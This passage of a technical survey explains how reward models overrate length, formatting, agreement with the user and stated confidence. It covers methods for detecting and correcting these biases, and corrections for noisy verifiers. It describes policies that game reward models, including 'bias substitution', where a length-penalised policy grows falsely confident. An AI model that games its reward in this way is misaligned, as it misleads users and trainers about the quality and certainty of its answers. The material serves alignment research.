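Length in a reward model is a harder case than either, because some or all of its correlation with the score may reflect real merit. Removing words from a response can show that the reward model responds to length itself, but showing that it responds too strongly also requires reference labels for the edited pair, which the jargon and structure pairs had. This problem hardly arises in the sentence task, because a shared word has no logical bearing on whether one sentence implies another.

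The same caution applies to Ravuru and Srivastava's findings on RewardBench 2, where they ran only the first two steps and tested no reward model. In the safety items, an apologetic refusal multiplied an answer's odds of being the better one by 161, presumably because many of those requests deserved a refusal. In the items on staying focused, long and heavily formatted answers were mostly the worse ones. These are patterns in the benchmark, and a reward model may be right to follow them.

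In *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a language model called the explainer is given two answers to a prompt and proposes behaviours that might explain why a reward model scored one higher, such as "breaks the solution into ordered steps". Another language model then adds the proposed behaviour to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one. The proposal passes if adding the behaviour raises the score and removing it lowers the score. He and colleagues use the results to train the explainer, with proposals that passed as preferred outputs and proposals that failed as rejected ones.

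The test used 300 new pairs, with three proposals for each. For one reward model, 48% of the trained explainer's proposals passed both edit tests, compared with 32% before this training and 36% for GPT-4o. A method that chose from a fixed list of attributes reached 21%. A pass on a single pair is weak evidence, because edits that moved scores up or down at random would pass both tests a quarter of the time. Behaviours that recur across many pairs are more convincing.

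From 50 pairs scored by another reward model, RM-Mistral-7B, He and colleagues drew six suspected offsets:

- padding an answer with restatements
- polished, expert-sounding language
- repeating the user's own details back
- widening the scope beyond the question
- more assertive wording, such as "you should expect" in place of "you can expect"
- adding precise-looking statements of uncertainty.

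The edits show that the reward model responds to such behaviours. The researchers judged separately that these behaviours are unrelated to quality, by filtering the list with another language model rather than by comparing scores with human choices. Stating an uncertainty, for example, can improve a response if the number is right.

He and colleagues then retrained the reward models with these behaviours added to rejected answers. RM-Mistral-7B's accuracy on a test of reward hacking rose from 70.2% to 78.7%. The same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2%, so most of the gain did not depend on knowing the offsets. The model's accuracy on a test of general judging ability fell from 63.5% to 62.2%.

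Wang and colleagues search for biases in rounds. A language model proposes features, the program measures them on controlled pairs, and the language model writes variations on the most promising ones. A feature counts as a bias if it raises the reward model's score but a judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, prefers answers without it. The search found that on questions about politics, Skywork-V2-8B gives higher scores to answers with three spaces between words. The first proposal, "contains spelling errors", came from a chance typo in one sampled answer, and two rounds later a variation about extra spacing raised the score. Of 17 candidates from the search, 10 held up on new prompts. *BiasScope* (2026) describes a related search for biases in judges, in which a second model looks for new biases in a judge's explanations of its own wrong verdicts.

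All these methods rely on a language model to propose the feature. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) instead extract features from preference data before a language model describes them. They convert each answer in a pair into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtract one embedding from the other. They then train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that reconstructs its input from a few active features, on these differences. It learns 32 features, about four of which are active for a typical pair. A language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes what distinguishes the answers. A second model applies that description to 300 other pairs, and they keep the description only if the resulting labels correlate with the feature.

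At this point nobody has looked at which answers people chose. The features show what a dataset can measure at all: if two answers never differ in tone, no number of labels will reveal a preference about tone. To find the preferences that people expressed, Movva and colleagues fit

P(A chosen) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a + b × feature + g × difference in word count)))

The coefficient b measures how much the feature matters when answers are equally long. Without the word-count term, b would also include the effect of length for any feature common in long answers.

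Movva and colleagues applied this method to seven datasets. One came from LMArena (since renamed Arena), a website where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. Refusing a request lowered an answer's chance of winning there by 31 percentage points, and users often chose an unsafe answer instead. A reward model that scores refusals lower therefore has no offset relative to those users' votes, but a large one relative to a safety standard. When Movva and colleagues reversed the labels of the 1,000 pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest, a reward model trained on the data improved from 8.9% to 46.2% on safety questions where guessing would give 25%, and its performance on other skills did not measurably decline.

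Another dataset, Community Alignment, shows how an offset can arise from reasonable choices. Answers that stressed environmental sustainability were 34 points less likely to win, although three-quarters of the raters placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. Movva and colleagues read the examples and found that sustainability was mostly irrelevant to the question. A reward model could learn to penalize it everywhere, even when the user asked about it.

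The features are correlations, as Movva and colleagues stress, and they leave part of the data unexplained. On average, they improved on guessing by 67% as much as a reward model trained on the same labels did. The remaining third may reflect preferences that nobody has described.

### When a search finds nothing

Ravuru and Srivastava found no pattern in Precise Instruction Following, one of the six RewardBench 2 subsets, where none of 95 candidates survived. They point out that the better answers may have no surface pattern in common, or may share one that a line of code of this kind cannot express. Tone, topic and meaning are all hard to express that way.

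The empty result is weak evidence of how well a judge handles these items. Usami and colleagues tested a judge on 485 further items from the same benchmark. It never preferred one copy of an answer to another, and under the strict instruction it picked the better answer in 80% of comparisons overall but in 38% on Precise Instruction Following. Ties count as failures here, so the judge may have abstained more than it erred, but neither the null test nor the overall figure revealed the low score.

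Movva and colleagues removed maths, coding and other questions with objectively correct answers, partly because embeddings are unlikely to encode whether an answer is correct. If raters tend to prefer fluent wrong answers to clumsy right ones, the autoencoder might detect the fluency but would miss the error.

A search can also discard an offset it has found. Wang and colleagues count a feature as a bias only if their judge disagrees with the reward model about it. The judges that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested favored sycophantic answers far more than people did. If a judge like that were the reference, it would agree with a reward model that favored sycophancy, and the search would drop that bias from the list.

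## How is a known bias removed from a reward model?

A team that knows which feature a reward model overrates can adjust the scores, edit the model's internal representation of an answer, or retrain the model. Each approach can over-correct, because features such as length or agreement with the user sometimes correlate with quality.

### Adjusting the score

The simplest correction is a fixed length penalty:

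corrected score = score − a × number of characters

With a = 0.001, an answer loses half a point relative to one 500 characters shorter. How much that matters depends on the reward model's scale. On RewardBench 2, the average gap between the scores of better and worse answers ranged from 0.005 to 20 across the five reward models Fein and colleagues tested, so no single value of a suits all five.

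Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, applied this penalty to 33 public reward models. The average strength of the correlation between length and score fell only from 0.29 to 0.21. The penalty was too weak to affect some models and made others prefer short answers.

Huang and colleagues propose estimating the offset from the scores themselves. They treat each score as the sum of true quality and an offset that depends only on length. To compare answers A and B, they subtract the part of the lead that length alone would predict:

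corrected lead of A = (score of A − score of B) − (average score near A's length − average score near B's length)

The averages come from a large batch of scored answers to many prompts, so the method needs no human labels. It rests on three assumptions:

- **Independence.** For any two lengths, the difference in true quality between answers of those lengths is zero on average.
- **Density.** The batch contains enough answers near every length to give a reliable average.
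- **Smoothness.** The offset changes slowly with length, so answers of similar length have similar offsets.

If quality is independent of length, any difference in average score between two lengths comes from the offset. The other two assumptions let the team estimate the offset at, say, 1,000 characters from answers of 950 or 1,050 characters.

A plain average requires someone to decide how close in length answers must be to be averaged together. Huang and colleagues avoid most of this problem with locally weighted regression. For each length, the program takes a set fraction of the answers nearest to it, gives the closest ones the most weight and fits a straight line through their scores. The line's value at that length is the estimated average. The program then reduces the weight of answers that lie far from the fit and repeats the calculation. Processing 300,000 answers takes about 30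 seconds on one ordinary processor.

This method reduced the average strength of the correlation between length and score to 0.02. Applying the fixed penalty before the regression raised accuracy on RewardBench by an average of 3.11 points across the 33 models, though four models got worse, by about one point at most. The same regression, applied to the number of headings, lists and bold phrases instead of length, raised accuracy by 1.86 points.

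The calibration also made reward models better at ranking language models. Huang and colleagues used eight reward models with a strong length bias to rank 184 language models by their answers to AlpacaEval, a set of 805 instructions. After calibration, the rankings agreed better with human votes on Arena, and one reward model's ranking had a correlation of 0.975 with an Arena ranking. They also measured how much a language model's win rate varied when they asked it to be brief or detailed. This variation was 9% to 12% with the calibrated reward models and 12% to 38% with the fixed penalty.

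Huang and colleagues scored five answers to each of about 60,000 instructions and trained models on the best and worst answers as a preference pair. Calibrating the scores raised the win rate on AlpacaEval by about 9.5 points for Llama-3-8B and 7 points for Gemma-2-9B, compared with training on the original scores. This win rate is already adjusted for length, which favours a length correction. But the models trained on calibrated scores also lost less performance on eight general benchmarks, so the length adjustment probably does not explain the whole gain. The fixed penalty also worked well in these experiments.

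### When the correction removes quality

The independence assumption is the weak point because longer answers are sometimes better. Suppose short answers to a set of prompts score 1.0 on average and long ones 1.8. On one prompt, a short answer scores 1.5 and a long one 2.0.

| | Short answer | Long answer | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original score | 1.5 | 2.0 | Long, by 0.5 |
| Average score at that length | 1.0 | 1.8 | |
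| Score after subtracting the average | 0.5 | 0.2 | Short, by 0.3 |

The short answer now wins because it is unusually good for its length. This is the right result if the whole gap of 0.8 between the averages is an offset. But if long answers really are better by 0.5 on average, only 0.3 of the gap is an offset. The correction should then lower the long answer's score by only 0.3 relative to the short one's, leaving it ahead by 0.2. The calibration has over-corrected by 0.5, the average difference in quality that it treats as zero.

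Huang and colleagues show that multiplying the estimated offset by a constant can weaken the correction smoothly. In this example the right constant is 0.3/0.8, or 0.375. Finding it requires reference labels for short and long answers, because the scores alone would have the same gap of 0.8 whether quality accounted for none of it or most of it.

The improvement on RewardBench suggests that, for most of those 33 models, length bias did more harm than the calibration did, but it doesn't show that the calibration subtracted the right amount for any of them.

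### Removing a direction inside the model

A reward model converts a prompt and an answer into a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, and its last layer turns that list into a score. Fein and colleagues change the hidden state before the last layer reads it. They collect hidden states for wordy and concise answers, average each group and subtract one average from the other. After scaling the result to length one, they have a direction p that points from concise to wordy:

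p = (average of wordy − average of concise) / length of that difference

For any new answer with hidden state h, they then remove the part of h that lies along p:

corrected h = h − s × (p · h) × p

Here p · h is the dot product, which measures how far h extends in the direction p, and s is the strength of the correction, normally 1.

Suppose hidden states had only two numbers instead of thousands, and averaged (1, 2) for concise answers and (4, 6) for wordy ones. The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so p is (0.6, 0.8). If the last layer computes the score as 0.2 times the first number plus 0.1 times the second, concise answers score 0.4 on average and wordy ones 1.4. The correction turns both averages into (−0.32, 0.24), which gives a score of −0.04, so wordy answers no longer score one point higher on average.

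When the last layer is linear, as in this example, the correction amounts to subtracting a multiple of p · h from the score. This is similar to a length penalty, but it uses the model's internal measure of wordiness instead of the character count.

The examples determine what the direction captures. Fein and colleagues used GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, because a solution can become longer without becoming more or less correct. For each problem, they had a language model write a wrong solution (184 words on average), a concise correct one (171) and a wordy version of the correct one (477). They then measured how often each reward model scored the correct solution above the wrong one.

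| Reward model | Concise correct solution preferred, before → after | Wordy correct solution preferred, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% → 45.8% | 83.7% → 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% → 78.9% | 67.5% → 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% → 84.5% | 71.0% → 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% → 81.9% | 56.2% → 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% → 75.3% | 67.7% → 69.8% |

DeBERTa, the oldest of the five models, performed at chance when the solutions had similar lengths. Its 84% accuracy on wordy solutions came from a preference for length, which the correction removed. The four newer models had the opposite offset and were less accurate when the correct solution was wordy. Their developers had chosen training data to prevent a preference for long answers, and Fein and colleagues conclude that such efforts can overcorrect. The correction reduced the AllenAI model's gap from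 25 points to 6 but had little effect on Skywork-Llama-8B.

On RewardBench 2, the AllenAI model's scores rise with length (a correlation of 0.37), even though the model penalises wordy maths solutions. A team that relied on this correlation would take points away from long answers, which would make the penalty on those solutions worse. The correction from the maths problems instead raised the correlation to 0.44. Either the longer answers in RewardBench 2 tend to be better, or the model penalises length in maths and rewards it elsewhere. Either way, a team would need to check the offset on the kind of prompts it plans to use.

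Correcting for length lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 only slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%. Fein and colleagues had set a generous limit of 5 points on the acceptable loss.

They used the same method to correct a bias against hedging. Adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" to a correct answer lowered the reward models' accuracy by an average of 22.6 points. After they removed the direction for hedging, the drop was below 2 points for every model.

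### Comparing the two corrections

Fein and colleagues also compared their projection with Huang and colleagues' regression. For each prompt, a small language model wrote 64 answers and each reward model picked the best. The table gives averages over the five reward models.

| Measure | No correction | Regression | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength of length correlation within a prompt, AlpacaEval | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
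| Win rate against no correction, AlpacaEval | 50% | 49.7% | 51.1% |
| Strength of length correlation within a prompt, GSM8K | 0.076 | 0.096 | 0.007 |
| Accuracy of the chosen answers, GSM8K | 62.1% | 61.2% | 62.8% |

When Fein and colleagues pooled the AlpacaEval answers to all prompts, the regression reduced the correlation between length and score from 0.32 to 0.04, as intended. But choosing the best of 64 answers means comparing answers to the same prompt, and among those answers the correlation became slightly stronger on average.

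Differences between prompts can make a length correction penalize longer answers. Suppose a factual question gets answers of 100 and 200 words that both score 0, and an essay request gets answers of 500 and 600 words that both score 2. Length doesn't affect the score within either prompt, but a straight line fitted to the four scores rises by 0.47 per 100 words. Subtracting that line gives the shorter answer to each prompt a lead of 0.47. Without the correction, the constant difference between the prompts would have cancelled in training.

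After the regression, the four newer reward models favoured shorter answers on AlpacaEval, while all five models favoured longer answers on GSM8K. A likely reason for the GSM8K result is that harder problems have longer solutions and lower scores, so a line fitted to all the problems together slopes downward, and subtracting it adds points for length.

The projection's advantage is small. Nearly all of its gain on GSM8K came from DeBERTa, whose accuracy rose by 3.6 points, while the other four models changed by 0.2 points or less. On AlpacaEval, both corrections made the AllenAI model worse, and its win rate with the projection was only 46% against the uncorrected version. The AlpacaEval test also used a less carefully chosen direction, based on the longest and shortest answers to each prompt. Those answers can differ in quality as well as length, so removing that direction could also remove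 information about quality.

These results are compatible with the gains Huang and colleagues found in training, where they also chose among answers to the same prompt. They used older reward models that strongly favoured length, so they had a large offset to remove. Among the newer models Fein and colleagues tested, no correlation within AlpacaEval prompts exceeded 0.14 before correction. An imprecise correction can easily do more harm than an offset of that size.

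### Why agreement with the user resists removal

Fein and colleagues also tried the projection on sycophancy. They added a suggested answer to each question, such as "I think the answer is 12", and calculated the direction from disagreeing replies to agreeing ones. Removing that direction often made the reward models less likely to favour a user's incorrect suggestion, as intended, but it also made them less likely to favour a correct one.

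On a set of mixed reasoning tasks, the correction reduced how often a wrong suggestion misled Skywork-Qwen-8B on questions it got right unaided, from 37% to 16%. But it also reduced how often a correct suggestion helped on questions the model got wrong unaided, from 57% to 17%. On maths questions, the AllenAI model did worse in both respects after the correction: wrong suggestions misled it more often (89%, up from 76%) and correct ones helped it far less often (28%, down from 96%).

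Agreement is a fault only when the user is wrong. A single direction for agreement doesn't encode whether the user is right, so the correction treats "yes, it's 12" the same way whether or not 12 is right. Fein and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the hidden states to separate agreement with right suggestions from agreement with wrong ones. Its area under the curve, where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation, ranged from 0.49 to 0.77. For separating wordy answers from concise ones, the area was above 0.99 in the four newer reward models.

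This suggests that a better linear direction would not solve the problem. The correction has to depend on whether the user's claim is true, and judging that is already the reward model's main task.

### Switching off formatting features

Subtracting a direction can also remove other information that lies along it. In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) try to be more selective by using sparse autoencoders to split hidden states into separate features. They used existing autoencoders for Llama-3.1-8B, the language model on which their six main reward models were based.

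To find features for formatting, they generated 500 pairs of answers with the same words, where only one answer in each pair had Markdown formatting such as bold text and lists. They chose the top ten features that were consistently more active in the formatted version. When the reward model scores a new answer, their program sets these features to zero and rebuilds the hidden state from the rest.

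They tested the method on RM-Bench, which has three kinds of comparison between a right and a wrong answer. In Easy comparisons the right answer has better formatting, in Hard ones the wrong answer does, and in Normal ones the formatting is equal. On average, accuracy rose by 7.3 points on Hard comparisons and fell by 5.1 on Easy ones and 1.0 on Normal ones. A loss on Easy comparisons is expected, because a bias toward formatting had been helping the models there. The small loss on Normal comparisons better measures the damage to the models' judgment.

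The correction also left much of the bias in place. Before the change, one Skywork model scored 88.9% on Easy comparisons and 47.3% on Hard ones, a gap of 41.6 points. After it, the model scored 83.9% and 56.5%, which is still a large gap of 27.4 points.

Applying the features found in one model to another can over-correct. When Sun and colleagues used the Skywork model's features to correct a reward model called Tulu, Tulu's accuracy rose from 34% to 62% on Hard comparisons but fell from 92% to 54% on Easy ones. Its average accuracy over all comparisons fell from 66.5% to 60.0%.

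Sun and colleagues argue that a sparse autoencoder is necessary because a simpler method failed. They averaged the difference between the hidden states for formatted and plain text and subtracted it at every layer they edited. Average accuracy fell to between 48% and 60% across the six models, compared with 50% for guessing. The Skywork model scored 21% on Easy comparisons and 82% on Hard ones, so its preference for formatting had reversed.

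We can infer little about the projection from that failure, because Sun and colleagues subtracted the same vector from every answer, including answers with no formatting. The projection removes only as much as each answer has in the chosen direction, and Fein and colleagues apply it once, just before the model computes the score. Their results on length show that a correction can work without a sparse autoencoder, at least for some features. Neither paper tests both methods on the same feature.

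### Changing how the reward model learns

A developer can also build the correction into training. An early example is ODIN (2024), which gives a reward model two outputs, one for length and one for quality, so that a developer can train a policy on the quality score alone. Like the regression, it has to deal with the part of quality that is truly correlated with length. Fein and colleagues cite later work that found that methods for separating length from quality often over-correct.

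Retraining on counterfactual examples, as Bharadwaj and colleagues did, also requires a named feature. Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *CHARM*, start instead from the language models whose answers a reward model overrates. They compare each language model's average score from the reward model with its Arena rating. Gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO, a small preference-trained model, stood out because reward models scored it above much stronger models.

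Arena ratings use the Elo system from chess, in which the difference between two ratings predicts how often one side wins:

expected win rate = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of rival − own rating)/400))

Suppose the overrated model is 100 points below its rival, so people should prefer its answers 36% of the time, but the reward model prefers them 80% of the time. Zhu and colleagues add a constant to all the overrated model's scores, chosen so that its average win probability becomes 36%. If its scoring lead were the same on every prompt, the constant would follow from the Bradley-Terry rule. A win rate of 80% corresponds to a lead of 1.39 and one of 36% to a lead of −0.57, so the constant would be −1.96. Because real leads vary from prompt to prompt, a program finds the constant by trial and improvement.

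For each of 20,000 prompts, they then pair an answer from the overrated model with one from GPT-4o-mini and use the adjusted scores to label the pair. They retrain the reward model on these labels. As a control, they also retrain it on labels from the unadjusted scores.

| Reward model | Original accuracy on RM-Bench | Retrained, no adjustment | Retrained, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 69.9% | 70.0% | 71.5% |
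| FsfairX | 67.7% | 67.6% | 68.5% |
| Mistral | 64.7% | 65.2% | 65.2% |
| GRM | 67.9% | 68.4% | 69.0% |
| BTRM | 66.3% | 65.8% | 66.0% |

The adjustment helped most for Skywork, which overrated the Gemma model the most. BTRM, which overrated it the least, ended slightly below its original accuracy. For Mistral, the whole gain came from the additional training. Zhu and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on preferences from the Skywork model. On an instruction-following test, the policy scored 74.5% after training with the adjusted reward model and 72.3% after training with the original, compared with 72.1% before training.

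Although CHARM doesn't require anyone to name a feature, the reward model still has to learn the correction from features of the text. Before the adjustment, emojis occurred 2.4 times as often in the preferred answers as in the rejected ones, and afterwards 0.6 times as often. For bold text, the ratio fell from 1.2 to 0.9. The overrated model tends to use emojis and bold text, so the new labels penalize them even where they help the reader.

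A single constant also hides differences between tasks. Zhu and colleagues measured the mismatch between the reward model's win rate and the expected one, where zero means no mismatch, and found 0.32 for maths and reasoning but 0.89 for factual questions. Using a separate constant for each of six kinds of prompt raised accuracy on RM-Bench by another 0.9 points. All these versions use Arena votes as the reference labels, so the corrected reward model reflects the voters' preferences, including the dislike of refusals that Movva and colleagues found.

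### Correcting a preference for stated confidence

Some policies are trained to state their confidence in an answer, for example on a scale from 0 to 10. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested whether reward models favour high numbers regardless of the answer. They attached a confidence of 7–10 to one copy of an answer and 0–3 to another. The reward model ArmoRM preferred the confident copy for 97% of good answers and 87% of bad ones. When they gave the low number to the good answer and the high number to the bad one, its accuracy fell from 92% to 41%.

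Leng and colleagues make the correction for confidence depend on the answer's quality, because subtracting a fixed amount would wrongly penalise high confidence in good answers. They propose two methods, named after proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common training algorithm.

PPO-M retrains the reward model. It uses ordinary preference pairs and attaches a high and a low confidence to both answers. The training penalty for each pair is

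−log P(preferred answer, high confidence beats low) − log P(rejected answer, low confidence beats high)

with both probabilities from the Bradley-Terry rule. The reward model learns to favour high confidence on preferred answers and low confidence on rejected ones. This needs no new labels, but a preferred answer is only better than its rival, and both may be wrong.

PPO-C leaves the reward model alone and changes the reward during training. A program removes the confidence statement, scores the answer without it and compares the score with a running average of recent scores:

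reward = score + 2 × (score − running average) × (confidence − 0.5)

Here the confidence is on a scale from 0 to 1. With a running average of 1.0, the formula gives these rewards:

| Score without the confidence statement | Reward at confidence 0.9 | Reward at confidence 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

High confidence raises the policy's reward when an answer scores above the running average and lowers it when the answer scores below. Because that average covers different prompts, constant offsets that would normally cancel affect the reward. If a reward model adds 0.5 to the score of every answer about cooking, a mediocre recipe can score above average, and the policy gets more reward for being confident about it.

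Both methods reduced the gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy compared with ordinary PPO, while maintaining or improving accuracy. For a model based on Llama-3-8B, PPO-M reduced this gap by 6.4 points on GSM8K and raised accuracy by 2.7 points.

Fein and colleagues tried their projection on the same problem, using the labels "low", "medium" and "high". They measured the correlation between a reward model's preferred label and whether the model had identified the correct answer. For Skywork-Qwen-8B, removing the confidence directions at full strength raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39, but at 1.5 times that strength the correlation fell to almost zero. For Skywork-Llama-8B, removing them at full strength lowered the correlation from 0.35 to 0.13. That model's preference for confidence contained useful information, and the projection removed that information along with the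 offset.

### What each method requires

| Method | What the team must know | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalty | The feature and the size of its offset | Nothing |
| Regression on local averages | The feature, and that quality does not vary with it | A few hundred scored answers or more |
| Projection | The feature | Answers with and without it, and access to hidden states |
| SteerRM | The feature | Matched pairs, and a sparse autoencoder that fits the model |
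| ODIN | The feature | Training a reward model with two outputs |
| CHARM | Which language model the reward model overrates | Human ratings of that model and a rival, and retraining |
| PPO-M | That stated confidence is the problem | Preference pairs, and retraining |
| PPO-C | That stated confidence is the problem | Control of the policy's training |

A fixed penalty requires someone to supply the size of the offset. The regression replaces that number with an assumption about quality, which is easy to overlook because the method runs without labels. With matched pairs, a team can hold quality roughly constant, as Fein and colleagues did with maths solutions, but this is harder for advice or essays. CHARM is useful when nobody can say what is wrong with the overrated answers, provided enough people have voted on them.

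### Training a policy on the corrected reward

Most of these tests score a fixed set of answers. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) shows that a correction can look successful on such a set and still make the trained policy worse.

In one experiment, researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with group-normalised training and subtracted a length penalty from the reward. The strongest penalty was 8 points per 100 tokens, where a token is a word or part of a word. Compared with training without a penalty, it shortened the average answer from 204 tokens to 170. But accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of factual questions without answer options, fell from 56% to 41%. The model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and became a poorer guide to whether an answer was right. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test did not change, so a team that checked only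 length and multiple-choice accuracy would have concluded that the penalty worked.

Lamparth and colleagues call this bias substitution. Once length no longer increases reward, the policy earns reward through another feature that the reward model overrates. A length penalty discourages expressions of doubt because they add words, and reward models already tend to prefer confident answers. The experiment shows that the penalty caused the damage, because confidence and accuracy stayed at their starting levels without it.

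Over-correction may also have contributed. The reward model, Skywork-Llama-8B, already scored wordy solutions too low in the maths test, and the researchers chose the size of the penalty without estimating an offset. A penalty that matched a measured offset might have done less harm.

They also prove that no score on a fixed set of answers can distinguish a successful correction from substitution or over-correction, even if the true quality of every answer in the set is known, because the trained policy depends on the starting model as well as the reward. They construct four starting models for which the same corrected reward produces identical scores on the fixed set but leads to different outcomes: a clean improvement, an improvement with a side effect, harm through another feature, and harm from over-correction.

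Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published methods and found none with enough reported evidence to rule out substitution. For twelve of them, there was evidence that a policy improved after the correction, but too few other features were measured to show whether another bias had grown.

They recommend comparing the corrected and uncorrected rewards in a short training run or best-of-n selection, using at least two different starting models, and measuring correctness, length, stated confidence and sycophancy in the results. This comparison can detect substitution only among the features the team measures.

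## What can be corrected when an automatic checker gives the reward?

For maths and programming, developers often replace the reward model with a verifier. It checks the final answer or runs the code against tests, then gives a reward of 1 or 0. A false positive is a wrong answer that the verifier accepts, and a false negative is a right answer that it rejects. The false-positive rate is one minus the specificity, and the false-negative rate is one minus the sensitivity.

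Rule-based checkers tend to reject correct answers, while language models tend to accept wrong ones. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of such errors. In one study, on 500 competition problems, a rule-based checker produced 10.4% false negatives and no false positives, while a language model produced 16.2% false negatives and 33.6% false positives.

### Undoing random errors

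Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, propose two corrections. Both assume that the errors are random. In terms of the two error rates, the average reward is then

expected reward = FP rate + (1 − FP rate − FN rate) × true reward

where FP and FN stand for false positive and false negative, and the part in brackets is Youden's J. The backward correction solves this equation for the true reward:

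corrected reward = (reward − FP rate) / (1 − FP rate − FN rate)

Suppose a verifier has 10% false positives and 30% false negatives. An accepted answer then counts (1 − 0.1)/0.6 = 1.5, and a rejected one counts (0 − 0.1)/0.6, or about −0.17. The averages come out right:

- right answers: 0.7 × 1.5 − 0.3 × 0.17 = 1
- wrong answers: 0.1 × 1.5 − 0.9 × 0.17 = 0

Individual rewards can still be wrong after the correction. A right answer that the verifier rejects now gets a reward of −0.17 instead of 0. The correction also makes each mistake larger, because the gap between the rewards for accepted and rejected answers grows from 1 to 1/J. The gap is 1.67 when J is 0.6 and 10 when J is 0.1.

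The forward correction avoids this division and needs only the false-negative rate. It replaces the reward with a weight, which equals the FN rate for an accepted answer and the FN rate minus 1 for a rejected one. In the example, the weights are 0.3 and −0.7, and their averages are

- right answers: 0.7 × 0.3 − 0.3 × 0.7 = 0
- wrong answers: 0.1 × 0.3 − 0.9 × 0.7 = −0.6

Adding a constant to every reward does not change the average update, so only the gap of 0.6 matters. The policy moves in the same direction as with true rewards, but at 0.6 times the speed. A different false-positive rate would change the size of the gap but not the direction of the update.

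### Estimating false negatives during training

The false-negative rate can change as the policy improves, so Cai and colleagues estimate it at every training step. They send a random 10% of the rejected answers to a second verifier, a small language model called TinyV, and count each answer it accepts as ten false negatives because it sees only a tenth of the rejected answers.

Suppose the rule-based checker accepts 400 of 1,000 answers and rejects 600. The program appeals 60 of the rejections, and TinyV overturns 10. Scaled up to all 600 rejections, that gives an estimated 100 false negatives among 500 correct answers, a rate of 20%. To smooth out chance variation, the program then averages the new estimate with the previous smoothed value, using weights of 0.1 and 0.9 respectively.

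This estimate treats TinyV's verdicts as reference labels and assumes that every answer the rule-based checker accepted was right. If TinyV also accepted 5% of the 500 wrong answers in the example, the estimated rate would rise from 20% to about 24%.

### What the corrections gained

Cai and colleagues trained four models on maths problems and averaged their accuracy over six tests.

| Model | Before training | Rule-based checker | TinyV as the verifier | Rules and appeals | Appeals and forward correction |
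|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3% | 31.6% | 27.0% | 30.1% | 33.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2% | 50.8% | 49.6% | 51.2% | 53.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 12.6% | 15.9% | 8.7% | 14.1% | 17.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2% | 41.1% | 29.6% | 39.3% | 43.1% |

The forward correction raised the rule-based checker's result by 1.4 to 2.4 points. When models had eight attempts at each problem and needed only one right answer, two improved and two got slightly worse. Appeals without the correction helped only one of the four models, even though they gave some right answers the deserved reward.

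The gains were much larger when the researchers added the errors deliberately. In one test, the verifier accepted 20% of wrong answers and rejected either 5% or 45% of right ones, depending on the answer's format. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B reached 17.6% accuracy without a correction, which is below its starting accuracy, compared with 31.2% with the backward correction and 31.9% with the forward one.

*Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025) developed a similar correction for group-normalised training. The researchers estimated the error rates of existing reward models from data, and the correction raised scores by up to 6.7 points on maths tasks and 1.5 on code.

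### Does normalisation cancel the correction?

The backward correction only adds a constant to the rewards and multiplies them by a positive factor, and group normalisation cancels both changes. Suppose four answers earn 1, 0, 0 and 1. The correction turns these rewards into 1.5, −0.17, −0.17 and 1.5, with a mean of 0.67 and a standard deviation of 0.83. The advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1, the same as without the correction. The forward weights are the original rewards minus 0.7, so normalisation cancels that subtraction too.

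Cai and colleagues acknowledge this and leave out the usual normalisation. For the backward correction, they subtract the average corrected reward of the other answers in the group, then divide by a fixed or slowly changing number instead of the group's standard deviation. For the forward correction, they use the weights directly, without subtracting a group average.

This keeps the corrections from cancelling but doesn't show that they are useful. Egashira and colleagues describe the method as effectively a change in learning rate, and the algebra supports this description when the errors are random. On average, uncorrected rewards move the policy in the right direction at J times the normal speed. The backward correction restores the normal speed, and the forward correction only subtracts a constant.

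With a fixed KL penalty, however, random errors also lower the final accuracy, as El Mansouri and colleagues prove for group-normalised training. Dividing by J counteracts this by strengthening the reward relative to the penalty. But Cai and colleagues used a penalty weight of only 0.001, which is probably too small for this effect to explain their gains. Their optimiser, AdamW, also scales each update by the recent size of the gradients, so multiplying all the rewards by a constant should have little effect.

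The missing normalisation may explain part of the gain. If the verifier accepts all eight answers to a problem, normalised training gives each an advantage of zero, so the model learns nothing from them. The forward correction, with a false-negative rate of 30%, gives each a weight of 0.3 and makes all of them more likely. If the verifier rejects all eight, each gets a weight of −0.7 and becomes less likely. In theory these updates cancel out on average, but they can affect a real run with limited data.

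A fairer comparison would use the same unnormalised update with the uncorrected rewards, but Cai and colleagues do not report one. They did run the forward correction with deliberately wrong false-negative rates, between 10% and 30% when the true rate was 20%, and the results hardly changed. In El Mansouri and colleagues' tests with planted errors, one small Llama model did better with corrected noisy rewards than with accurate ones. The gains are real in these set-ups, but they may not come from cancelling the verifier's errors.

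### How much random error can training tolerate?

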